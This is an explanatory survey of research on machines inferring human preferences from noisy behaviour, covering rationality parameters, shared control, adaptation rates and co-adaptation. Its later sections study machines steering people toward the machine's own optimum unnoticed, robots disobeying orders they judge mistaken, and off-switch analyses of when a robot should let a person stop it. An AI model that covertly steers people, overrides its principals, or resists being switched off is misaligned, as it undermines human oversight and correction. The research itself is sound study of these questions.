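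A model that mixed both kinds of behavior predicted the would-be teachers' moves much better, but using it did not improve the machine's inferences. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict actions better than another but infer objectives worse. In their example, three observations come from people who want A and six from people who want B. Both groups take a certain action a third of the time, so an accurate model treats this action as no evidence either way. A model that wrongly doubles the action's frequency among people who want B predicts behavior less well, but estimates more accurately what the people who took the action wanted.

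The second model does better by luck. Its error cancels an error in the machine's starting assumption, which was that A and B were equally common when B was twice as common. An accurate model would have done just as well if the machine had started with the right proportions. Good predictions of what people do are therefore not enough to show that a machine has correctly inferred what they want.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

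Learning a person's whole way of planning is difficult, but a machine could start by learning how noisy their choices are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often fix the rationality parameter β, frequently at 1, regardless of the kind of feedback. Yet people may find it much easier to say which of two routes is better than to steer a robot along a good one.

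Their method gives the person practice tasks with a known objective and finds the β that best explains the responses, separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. The known objective specifies how much better one option is than another, which removes the ambiguity between a high β and a strong preference.

Overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. If a person chooses an option that is worse than the best one by an amount Δ, the noisy-choice model gives that choice a probability of at most

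exp(−βΔ)

With Δ = 2, this is 37 percent when β is 0.5 but 0.25 percent when β is 3. A machine that wrongly assumed the higher value could almost rule out the true objective after a single human mistake. If it assumed too low a value, it would still treat the true objective as possible but would learn more slowly, and if it assumed β = 0 it would learn nothing.

In a small study, seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid world with slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the machine learned from the demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could use the fitted β to decide when to avoid demonstrations. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations for very noisy people even when β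 was the same for both. A demonstrator acting almost at random has many uninformative actions to choose from, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two useful options.

Fitting β can partly compensate for a bias without correcting it. It helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, although a machine with the correct model of the bias often did much better. Fitting β didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic. The best value changed from one objective to another, so practice tasks were a poor guide to the best value for later tasks.

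Treating optimism as noise also wastes information. Chan and colleagues describe a person who can go past a dangerous hole toward one of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so a machine that models the optimism can infer which reward they prefer.

### Estimating rationality during shared control

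Practice tasks take time, and people may behave differently once the real task begins. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) instead estimate a person's reasoning while the person and a robot jointly control a system. They use a *level-k* model, in which people differ in how far they think ahead about their partner. A person at the lowest level ignores the robot. The robot's first policy is the best response to that person, the next human policy is the best response to that robot, and so on.

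The robot computes a small set of these policies before the task starts. During the task, it repeatedly compares how the system moved with how it would have moved under each human policy, and assigns more probability to the policies that predicted the movement well. Older comparisons gradually count for less, so the estimate can follow a person who changes their approach. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under these probabilities.

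In simulations, including one of a robot arm moving in a plane, the estimated probabilities moved closer to those that generated the simulated person's behavior. The robot also accumulated a lower cost than when it responded only to the most likely policy or averaged its stored responses.

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues avoid the hardest part of the problem, because the robot knows from the start what the two partners are trying to achieve and only has to learn how the person falls short. The method also can't identify behavior outside its collection of policies. If a real operator consistently misjudged gravity, like the players of the landing game, the robot would model them as some mixture of the reasoning levels it already had.

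## Can a machine reach a person's optimum without working out the objective?

A machine that learns a person's biases, or picks from ready-made models of them, relies on an explanation of the person's behavior, and a wrong explanation can mislead it. A group at the University of Washington has developed a method that doesn't need an explanation. The machine changes how it responds to the person, waits to see where their behavior settles, and uses the result as its next starting point.

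### How a machine's speed changes what people do

The work began with games in which the machine had a goal of its own. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) asked people to move a cursor to keep a bar as short as possible. The bar's height showed the person's cost, which depended on the cursor's position, *h*, and the machine's hidden action, *m*. The machine's cost neither matched the person's nor opposed it. Twenty people took part in each of three experiments.

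In the first experiment, the machine's best action was always to match the person's. At each step it closed a fixed fraction α of the gap:

new m = m + α(h − m)

This fraction is the machine's *gain*, or adaptation rate. The researchers tried seven gains, from 0, where the machine stayed at −0.2, to 1, where it copied the person immediately. As the gain rose, people's typical action moved from about −0.2 to about +0.2.

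Suppose someone moves the cursor a little to the right. If the machine is slow, the change they see in the bar is the change they would get if *m* were fixed. They settle at −0.2, a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own action. If the machine is fast, it follows them at once, so the bar shows the cost of moving both actions together. The best position is then +0.2, a *human-led Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the person acts first and takes the machine's response into account. If the machine updated 60 times a second, the rate at which the experimenters recorded data, it would take about four seconds to close half the gap at a gain of 0.003 and about a thirtieth of a second at 0.3.

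The published cost formulas give the following values for each outcome:

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Both sides predict each other correctly | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
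| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The person's objective stayed the same, but their average action changed sign with the machine's speed. Neither average was 0.1, the action they would take if they could also choose the machine's action. A machine that treated the average as the person's ideal would be wrong however many trials it observed. This would be true even if the person made no mistakes, because they were doing the best they could against that particular machine.

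In the second experiment, the machine also estimated how the person responded to it. It ran pairs of trials that differed only by a constant shift in its own action, then divided the change in the person's action by the change in its own. It used this ratio to update its policy, and the person adapted in turn. Over ten rounds, play moved toward the outcome where both sides predict each other correctly, which favors the person. The change in the machine's policy was statistically significant, but the change in people's actions was not.

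*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shift from Nash to Stackelberg when the person, the machine or both controlled two actions at once, with 30 people tested in each version. Another 30 people saw a small map of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed still. They ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them. The researchers suggest that people relied more on the map when they couldn't anticipate the machine.

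The 2024 study also simulated a person who tries two nearby positions, gives the machine time to respond to each, and moves toward the better one. This simple strategy reproduced the shift, even in a game with 64 human actions and 128 machine actions. A person who only followed the slope of their cost at the machine's current action would have reached the same equilibrium at every gain.

### Letting the person do the searching

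In the 2025 game, the machine no longer has a goal of its own. It shares the person's cost but can't see it. Isa and colleagues give it a running estimate of the best pair of actions, ĥ for the person and m̂ for itself. In the one-dimensional game, each round has three steps:

1. The machine holds its action at m̂ for one trial and records the person's average action, h′.
2. In a second trial, the machine ties its action to the person's, using m = m̂ + (h − ĥ). It now moves one unit whenever the person does. It records its own average action, m″.
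3. The machine replaces ĥ with h′ and moves m̂ a fraction α of the way toward m″.

In the paper's notation, the machine's action follows the person's with slope L in the first trial and L + Δ in the second. The experiments used L = 0, Δ = 1 and a gain of α = 1, which gives the steps above.

The cost in the experiments was

½h² + ½m²

so the best value of both actions was zero. When the machine holds still, the person moves to h = 0 whatever *m* is, so the first trial reveals nothing about the best *m*. In the second trial, the person can change *m* by moving.

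Suppose that ĥ is already 0 but m̂ is 0.6. If the person stays at 0 in the second trial, the cost is 0.18. Moving left also lowers the machine's action, and the lowest cost they can reach is 0.09, at h = −0.3 and m = 0.3. The machine keeps m = 0.3, and the next round lowers it to 0.15. Without noise, its error in *m* halves every round.

The machine never learns how strong the person's preferences are, and none of these steps requires it to. But the method does assume that people move toward lower costs, which is an assumption about rationality.

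### The 2025 experiments

Isa and colleagues recruited 80 people online for the one-dimensional game. The machine started from one of eight wrong estimates, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.65 centered on the optimum, with ten people for each. Every session had ten rounds. From all eight starting points, the machine's median estimate moved quickly toward the optimum, and the cost fell with it. The results closely matched a simulation of people who always responded perfectly.

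The median of ten people smooths out much of each person's noise, so it is better evidence of where the method heads on average than of how close it gets for any one person. The experimenters also removed anyone who failed an attention check five times. Passing required settling within an eighth of the screen's width of the best position, so this may have excluded some of the most variable people.

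Another 20 people played each of three larger games. The machine tests one connection between a human action and a machine action at a time, which increases the number of trials:

| Human actions | Machine actions | Trials per round | Seconds per trial | Time for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 min 20 s |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 min |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 12 min 30 s |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 20 min 50 s |

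(The times leave out attention checks and breaks.)

The machine also converged in these games, but the number of trials in a round is one plus the product of the machine's number of actions and the person's. An exoskeleton with four adjustable settings, worn by someone whose gait took ten numbers to describe, would need 41 trials a round.

Isa and colleagues prescribed the cost themselves, so they suggest assisted walking as a more realistic test. Researchers can measure energy use during walking and compare the method with existing ones that rely on such measurements. In many other settings, the person's true cost is unknown, so researchers could not check the machine's answer. The circle also showed participants their exact cost at every moment, whereas a person adjusting a real device may have only a vague sense of whether it is improving.

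### What noise does to the algorithm

The simulation left out noise, but its effect follows from the update rule. The calculation below is not in the paper. Suppose that the person's average action in each trial misses the best response by an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². After the first round, the machine's estimate of its own action changes by the rule

new m̂ = (1 − α/2)m̂ − (α/2)ĥ + αε

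Here ε is the error in the current round's second trial, and ĥ contains the error from the previous round's first trial. The old error in m̂ shrinks by a fraction α/2, and the two new errors add a variance of 5α²σ²/4. In the long run, the variance V settles where these effects balance:

V = (1 − α/2)²V + 5α²σ²/4

V = 5ασ²/(4 − α)

The square root of V is the noise floor for the machine's typical error. The same calculation works for other slopes in the second trial:

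| Gain α | Slope in second trial | Error removed per round | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.29σ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 0.85σ |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10% | 0.51σ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 1.07σ |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 2.08σ |

With a gain of α = 1, the machine's estimate is less precise than a single trial's average, even after hundreds of rounds, because it keeps replacing old information with new noise. A gain of 0.2 cuts the error floor by more than half but makes the machine much slower. If σ were 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the range of possible actions, a machine with a gain of 1 would reduce an initial error of 0.65 to below its error floor in four rounds. With a gain of 0.2, an error of about 0.23 would remain after all ten rounds. A high gain was therefore sensible for a short experiment.

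The figures for steeper slopes assume that σ stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. When the machine responds more strongly, a small movement by the person changes the circle's size more. If people's movements scatter because they can't see small differences in the circle, a stronger response might make them more precise.

Lowering the gain doesn't correct bias. If the person always settled a distance *b* too far to the right, the machine's estimates of both actions would end up wrong by *b* at any gain. The experiments were poorly suited to detecting such a bias because the software reversed the direction of the mouse at random between trials, to stop people from memorizing the best position. This would turn a steady pull to the right into an error with a random sign. A real device wouldn't reverse its controls at random, so the error would keep the same sign.

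### The 2026 guarantee

The 2025 paper leaves the conditions for convergence to future work, and the algorithm does not converge for every quadratic cost. Consider

½h² − 3hm + 5m²

which also has its minimum at zero but makes the person's best action depend strongly on the machine's. From an estimate of h = 0 and m = 0.1, one noiseless round at α = 1 raises the estimate's cost from 0.05 to 0.089, and the estimates then swing further and further from zero. The machine has combined the person's action from one trial with its own action from another, and the pair can be worse than the one it started with. For this cost, a gain below about 0.77 would restore convergence.

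The 2026 version, by Isa, Burden and Ratliff, avoids combining actions from different trials. It divides the interaction into *epochs*. At the start of each one, the helper (the machine) chooses a line through the last pair of actions that the two sides actually reached, then keeps its action on that line while the person adapts. In the notation of Isa's poster, *x* is the person's action, *u* is the helper's, and the helper follows

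u = u_last + νL(x − x_last)

The machine picks L at random from a set of directions. The *response gain* ν sets how strongly its action follows the person's, unlike the gain α, which governs updates between rounds. The person can always stay at the last pair of actions, so if they respond well, the cost can't rise.

The helper has to vary the direction of the line. In the earlier example, a person facing a line with slope 1 moves from (0, 0.6) to (−0.3, 0.3). Another epoch with the same slope would not move them, because they are already at the best point on that line. A line with slope −1 would pass through the optimum at (0, 0), so two epochs would be enough.

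For a person who responds noisily, the guarantee after *k* epochs is

average excess cost ≤ ρᵏ × initial excess cost + ε∞

The excess cost is the current cost minus the lowest possible cost. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks by the same factor every epoch (geometric convergence). The second term, ε∞, is the noise floor, expressed here as a cost.

The guarantee needs three assumptions. The first is that the cost is smooth, meaning its slope never changes abruptly. The second is the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the squared slope to be at least proportional to the excess cost. The cost ½h² + ½m² satisfies this condition, but a cost with a second, shallower valley doesn't, and someone could settle at the bottom of that valley. A wearer with two comfortable ways of walking might have such a cost. The third assumption, *subspace alignment*, seems to require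 that moving along the helper's lines can usefully reduce the cost often enough.

Isa's poster describes how two design choices affect the result:

- A small response gain makes progress slow, while a large one amplifies noise and raises the floor. The slopes of 0.5 and 2 in the noise table show the same tradeoff.
- Longer epochs give the person more time to adapt and speed up convergence across epochs, but can let in more noise during each one. Much depends on how the helper uses the time, since averaging actions over a longer period would usually reduce noise.

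The guarantee covers any optimizing partner that adapts well enough, including software. Isa and his co-workers also tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a reinforcement learning agent in place of the person.

This noise floor is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it doesn't rule out better methods. In the one-dimensional example, the machine's error could be 1.29σ or 0.51σ for the same person and the same σ, depending only on α. If the noise is independent and unbiased and the optimum stays fixed, a machine that lowered α gradually enough could bring its error arbitrarily close to zero.

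Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every efficient algorithm, but it has a different cause. In their assistance game, the human's preference can change every round. The researchers give learning rules with which the human and the machine earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

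The difficulty is the number of possible policies. With ten preferences and five actions each for the human and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs of human and assistant policies. The difficulty would remain even if one planner chose both policies and saw every preference after each round, so it doesn't come from human noise or from the assistant's inability to see what the human wants.

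### A robot that estimates the cost during use

Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, take the opposite approach and solve the inverse problem continuously. Their participants moved a wrist to follow a target on a screen while wearing a powered brace that carried a 1-kilogram load. The robot modeled each person as minimizing a weighted sum of tracking error and effort over a short period ahead. It repeatedly estimated the weights that best explained the most recent movement and force, then used them to predict the person's next actions and choose its own.

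The researchers fixed the scale of the cost function by setting the weight on effort to 1, so the other weights measure how much the person cares about accuracy compared with effort. Ten people alternated between taking part and letting the robot do the work. The estimated weight on position error rose and leveled off within about 15 seconds of active tracking, and fell close to zero when they were passive.

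Twenty other people then completed five assisted trials each. Differences between people accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in the estimated weight, and differences between trials by the same person accounted for the other 26 percent. The estimate therefore reflected something fairly stable about each person. The robot's assistance also reduced their effort and improved their tracking.

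But the estimated weight may not be a fixed objective. In another experiment, the researchers changed how much the robot prioritized saving the person effort. As the robot helped more, people pushed less, and their estimated weight on accuracy fell. If the model had fully separated the person's objective from their response to the robot, the weight should have stayed the same. Either people cared less about their own accuracy when the robot did more, or the model misclassified part of their adaptation as a change in what they wanted.

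The robot's predictions of people's force also had a systematic error of about 0.3 newton-meters, mostly from underestimating how hard they pushed. Hafs and colleagues think this happened because their model leaves out noise in sensing and movement, so it underestimates the errors people have to correct.

The wrist robot can adjust within seconds and predict movements toward a new target, but its designers had to specify the form of the person's cost function, and the robot needed access to the path the person was trying to follow. The method of Isa and colleagues needs neither. However, the optimum must stay the same over repeated trials, and the method finds only the best pair of actions, so it might have to start again if the task changed.

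### Steering people toward the machine's goal

A machine that can find a person's optimum by changing its responses can also use those changes to pursue its own optimum. In the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine again ran pairs of trials with slightly different slopes, but this time it compared its own cost in the two trials and adjusted the slope to reduce it. Over ten rounds, people's actions moved from near the Stackelberg equilibrium toward the machine's optimum, and the machine's final cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible.

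The formulas show why people would stay there. At the machine's optimum, where both actions are zero, moving the cursor right raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15. Increasing the machine's action lowers it at a rate of 22/75. If the machine moves 5/11 of a unit for every unit the person moves, the two effects cancel exactly:

22/75 × 5/11 = 2/15

The person then gains nothing from a small move in either direction. They are responding optimally to the cost they see, but that cost is now 0.096, compared with 0.080 at the Stackelberg equilibrium. Participants had no direct way to tell that this machine was pursuing its own goal, because the display looked the same in every experiment and the machine's actions were hidden.

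Steering can also happen by accident. In the 2024 study by Isa and colleagues, people who saw only the circle ended up near the machine's optimum at a gain of 0.01, although the machine was only following the slope of its own cost. Steering can be useful in rehabilitation, where Hafs and colleagues suggest changing the robot's level of assistance to encourage patients to do more of the work.

Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person could resist by anticipating how the machine chooses its policy, although the machine could then plan another step ahead. They did not see this escalation in their experiments. Human variability might also offer some protection, because the steering machine relied on the difference between just two trials, and that difference would have been harder to measure in a less consistent person.

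## How quickly should a machine adapt to noisy behavior?

In those games, a high gain let a machine learn within minutes but made its final answer less precise. The dial has the same tradeoff. A better method can remove it as long as the person's ideal stays fixed, but no method can remove it once the ideal starts to drift.

### Speed against precision

On the dial, a machine with gain α can use the same update rule as in the first cursor game, with *m* as its estimate of the ideal and *a* as the person's latest setting:

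new m = m + α(a − m)

If the ideal is fixed and each setting misses it by independent noise ε, the error in the estimate follows the rule

new error = (1 − α) × old error + αε

Each trial shrinks the old error by a factor of 1 − α but adds some new noise. In the long run, the variance V settles where these effects balance:

V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ²

V = σ²α/(2 − α)

The square root of V is the noise floor. With σ = 2, the floor is 1.15 at a gain of 0.5 and 0.46 at a gain of 0.1. The action-only algorithm in the previous section has a noise floor for the same reason, but the constants differ because each of its updates includes noise from two trials.

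The table shows the typical error of a machine whose first guess is 10 units from the ideal:

| Trials | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 0.1 | Shrinking gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 5.92 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The machine with the higher gain is more accurate for the first 21 trials, and the other machine is more accurate after that. The machine in the last column uses a gain of 1 on the first trial, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. Its estimate is therefore the average of all the settings so far, and its error is σ/√n, which has no floor. So when the ideal is fixed, a noise floor results from the machine's design.

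Because the gain keeps shrinking, the machine barely responds to anything new after a thousand trials. If the person's ideal then jumped by 5 units, the average would need another thousand settings to move halfway there.

### When the ideal drifts

Now suppose the ideal moves between trials by a random step with a standard deviation of q = 0.2. Each step is too small to notice on its own, but after a hundred trials the ideal will typically be about 2 units from where it started.

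A machine with a constant gain now has two sources of error. It picks up noise from the latest settings, and it lags behind the moving ideal. The variance of its error settles at

V = (α²σ² + (1 − α)²q²)/(α(2 − α))

| Gain | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.095 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
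| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 1.16 |

(The two errors combine through their squares, so they add up to more than the total.)

The best constant gain is about 0.095, and halving or doubling it increases the error by less than a fifth. Averaging all the settings works best when the ideal is fixed, but it fails when the ideal changes. The average is most accurate after about 17 trials, with an error of 0.67. The error then grows to 1.16 after a hundred trials and 3.65 after a thousand, because most of the settings in the average reflect an ideal the person no longer has.

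Engineers often track a changing quantity with a *Kalman filter*, which calculates the best gain for each trial. The filter keeps a running value for the variance of its own error, V, and repeats three steps:

1. It adds the uncertainty from the latest drift: P = V + q².
2. It sets the gain to α = P/(P + σ²), which is high when the estimate is uncertain compared with a new setting.
3. It moves the estimate by that gain and reduces the variance to V = (1 − α)P.

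If the filter's first guess has a standard deviation of 5, the gain is 0.86 on the first trial, 0.47 on the second, 0.21 on the fifth and 0.13 on the tenth. It levels off at 0.095, where each new setting removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. The variance of the estimate is then ασ², so the typical error is √(0.095 × 4), or about 0.62. The last seven settings make up about half of the estimate's weight.

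However long the machine watches, its error never falls below 0.62. If the noise and the drift both follow bell curves and the machine knows their sizes, no estimate based on the settings has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter's. Under these conditions, variability sets a hard limit on how well a machine can know what someone wants.

The limit exists only when the person's behavior is noisy and their ideal drifts. A perfectly consistent person would reveal their current ideal with every setting, and the machine could average out the noise if the ideal never changed. The error is roughly the square root of qσ, where q measures the drift and σ the noise, so halving the noise would reduce the error by only about 30 percent.

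The limit also depends on how the ideal moves. If it tended to return to a favorite level, or changed with the time of day, the machine could predict part of the movement. If it drifted over time rather than with each use of the dial, four times as many settings per hour would reduce the error to about 0.44. So watching more often may reduce the error below the limit, even though watching for longer does not.

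The calculation also assumes that the ideal drifts. In the reaching experiments, the monkeys' movements drifted even though the targets stayed in place. A machine should adjust when the ideal drifts but not when only the aim does, and the settings alone may not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

### How people set their own gain

People face a similar problem. After missing a target, a person must decide how much of the error to correct on the next attempt without knowing how much of it was chance.

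Van Beers (2012) tested whether people behave like a Kalman filter in *How Does Our Motor System Determine Its Learning Rate?* Participants made 30 reaches in a row to each of 24 targets, without seeing their hand. After each reach they saw a dot exactly where they had landed, a blurry cloud of dots around that point, or nothing. The first reach to a new target was often far off, so a Kalman filter would have started with a high gain and then lowered it. People corrected their early errors more slowly than the filter would have. A simpler model with one fixed gain for each kind of feedback fitted the data better. The gain was about 0.33 to 0.40 with clear feedback, 0.29 to 0.33 with blurry feedback and 0.15 to 0.29 with none.

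People correct less when feedback is less reliable, but they don't seem to recalculate the gain for every movement. That may be a sensible shortcut, since in the dial example a gain somewhat above or below the best one reduces accuracy only slightly.

Some participants who saw no feedback made an accurate first reach and then became less accurate. They were correcting toward the place where their hand felt on target, which was slightly off the actual target. No choice of gain would have prevented this, because the signal guiding their corrections was biased.

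A Kalman filter's gain also depends on the source of the noise. Planning errors are more worth correcting than execution errors, which come from the muscles, so a person's gain should rise with planning noise and fall with execution noise. Van der Vliet, Frens and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related*, with 69 people who each made 900 movements. In the second half, the display gradually rotated the cursor's path by up to 9 degrees in either direction, and the researchers measured how quickly people compensated.

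People with more planning noise adapted faster, and people with more execution noise adapted more slowly. Each person's gain had a correlation of 0.54 with the gain a Kalman filter would use for that person's noise. This is a loose match, accounting for about 29 percent of the variation in gain between people. It is compatible with van Beers's result, since a person could have a fixed gain that suits their usual noise.

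### Correcting more can add variability

Ahn, Zhang and Sternad (2016), in *Noise Induces Biased Estimation of the Correction Gain*, analyze a simple model of a person who corrects a fraction B of each error. All the noise comes from execution, with variance σ². The variance of the person's actions settles at

2σ²/(2 − B) = σ² + σ²B/(2 − B)

The last term has the same form as the machine's noise floor, with B in place of α. Someone who corrects a third of each error increases the variance of their actions by 20 percent, and someone who corrects the whole error doubles the variance.

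Knelange and López-Moliner (2020), in *Increased error-correction leads to both higher levels of variability and adaptation*, had 17 people use a stylus to intercept a moving target, then secretly delayed the cursor by a tenth of a second. The people whose speed had varied more before the delay adapted to it better. They had also been speeding up after arriving late and slowing down after arriving early, while the less variable people showed no clear sign of doing so. The researchers therefore think that stronger error correction caused both the variability and the better adaptation, though they call the results inconclusive. The more variable people could instead have adapted better because they had learned from exploring different speeds.

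These corrections can help a machine that averages the settings. Suppose someone using the dial senses each error accurately and corrects a third of it the next time. A setting that is too high then tends to be followed by a lower one, so the errors partly cancel. In the model of Ahn and colleagues, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. With σ = 2, a hundred settings would give an error of about 0.04, compared with 0.2 for someone who made no corrections. Planning noise would reduce this advantage, and if the person misjudged their errors in a consistent direction, the average would converge on the wrong level.

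A machine might adjust its own gain based on a person's, but a person's gain is hard to measure accurately. Ahn and colleagues simulated people with known gains and estimated those gains by *least squares*, a standard way of fitting a line to data. Even with 800 trials, the estimates averaged about 170 percent too high when the true gain was 0.25, and 17 percent too high when it was 0.75. A chance error usually disappears on the next trial whether or not the person responds to it, and its disappearance looks like a correction. A longer record doesn't solve the problem, but a formula that allows for this effect reduced the average error to less than 5 percent.

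### When the person is adapting too

People change their behavior as they learn to use an adaptive machine, so the machine's updates affect the behavior it is tracking. Researchers call this *co-adaptation*. Much of the evidence about learning rates comes from interfaces for people with limited movement.

De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020), in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, studied an interface that turns arm movements into cursor movements. Sensors on the arms of 20 unimpaired volunteers produced eight signals, which the interface combined into two cursor coordinates, so many arm movements had no effect on the cursor. The researchers set up the interface for each person using 35 seconds of free movement, choosing the two combinations of signals that varied most.

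The interface then stayed the same for half the participants. For the others, it kept adjusting toward the combinations that varied most as they practiced. It learned only from how people moved, without using the location of the targets.

The researchers started from a formula that gave each new observation a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of observations so far. This is the shrinking gain from the dial example, and they rejected it because the interface would stop adapting while people were still learning. They instead used a constant gain of 0.002, which, at about ten updates a second, gradually replaced old information over about a minute.

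Over 18 minutes of practice, the share of people's arm movement that affected the cursor rose from 43 to 74 percent with the adaptive interface. With the fixed interface, it went from 48 to 58 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. People with the adaptive interface were also closer to the target two seconds after it appeared. But both groups took about the same time to complete a reach, and they did equally well on a new task, following a moving target.

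*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) simulated this kind of interface with 400 combinations of learning rates for the user and the interface. The two matched each other best when their rates were similar. A fast interface with a slow user was one of the worst combinations, because the interface kept changing before the user could adjust to it. An interface slower than its user still helped, though it took longer and sometimes settled on a worse solution. If the user's rate is unknown, it is therefore safer to set the interface too slow than too fast, and De Santis recommends a gain of about 0.001.

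De Santis notes that this seems to conflict with an earlier study of a muscle-controlled device, which found that unequal rates were more likely to produce a stable result. The simulated users also had no task. They learned to make movements that had a large effect on the cursor, so the simulations show which rates make control efficient, but not which rates best help people get what they want.

There is also a case for a machine that doesn't adapt at all. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) study devices that turn brain activity into cursor movement. They treat co-adaptation as a search for the best combination of what the machine does and what the user does. If a designer can calculate that combination in advance, they can build the machine's half and let the user learn the other half, and having the two adapt to each other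 could do no better.

That argument assumes that the designer knows the user's objective and what the user can learn, and that the user does learn it. It is consistent with the results for the arm interface, where the fixed version came from half a minute of free movement and was probably far from the best possible. A designer who doesn't know what the user wants can't calculate the best design in advance, so the machine may have to adapt. If it finds a good design, it can then lower its gain and leave the rest of the learning to the user.

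### Should a machine obey every command?

A machine that always follows the person's latest instruction has a gain of one. On the dial, it would repeat all of the person's errors. Averaging a few settings would remove most of this error if the ideal were fixed, but the machine would then no longer do what the person had just asked for.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice. In its model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The person's objective is a weighted sum of the actions' features, and only the person knows the weights. The robot treats each order as noisy evidence about the weights, then takes the action with the highest expected value, even if the person ordered a different one.

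If its model of the person is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It could always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. The two robots do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when the order is right. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from this robot, but they have to wait longer because their orders are less informative.

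The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something its owner cares about. For example, if the owner wants to avoid caffeine in the evening, a robot that judges coffee only by its strength and temperature might treat every order for decaf as a mistake and keep bringing regular coffee. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to while they learned, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. It is therefore safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

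A robot can also check whether its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the weights that best explain the orders it has seen should follow a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The robot can therefore treat each order as if it were the first, and if it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably incomplete. In the simulations, one robot obeyed its first ten orders while running this test, and kept obeying if its model failed. It did better than the original robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

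Another advantage of relying only on the weights that best explain the orders is that the robot will choose the same actions even if its rationality parameter β is wrong, because a wrong β only rescales the weights. A robot that also uses prior expectations about the weights is more accurate when β is right but more vulnerable to a wrong β, because β determines how much an order counts against those expectations.

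### When a person can overrule the machine

The stakes are higher when the command is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know whether the person wants it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for them, because they will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad.

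If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the answer depends on who is more reliable. Suppose that the robot is 90 percent sure the action is worth 2 to the person, and otherwise it is worth −2. Acting immediately is worth 1.6 on average. If the person makes the right decision with probability *c*, waiting is worth

0.9 × 2c − 0.1 × 2(1 − c) = 2c − 0.2

This is more than 1.6 only if *c* is above 0.9. When the possible benefit and harm are equal, the robot should let the person decide only if the person is more likely than the robot to be right. If the possible harm is five times as large as the benefit, the robot should let the person decide if they are right more than about 64 percent of the time.

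Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula. The robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the advantage of waiting is

s² × (how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, a benefit that grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose by waiting if the person overruled it at random. As the robot's uncertainty falls, it has less reason to wait for someone who makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

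Sometimes a machine should be hard to overrule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine is dangerous. If it does not account for a day-long offset in someone's dial settings, it will be far too confident in its estimate and could overrule a person who is right.

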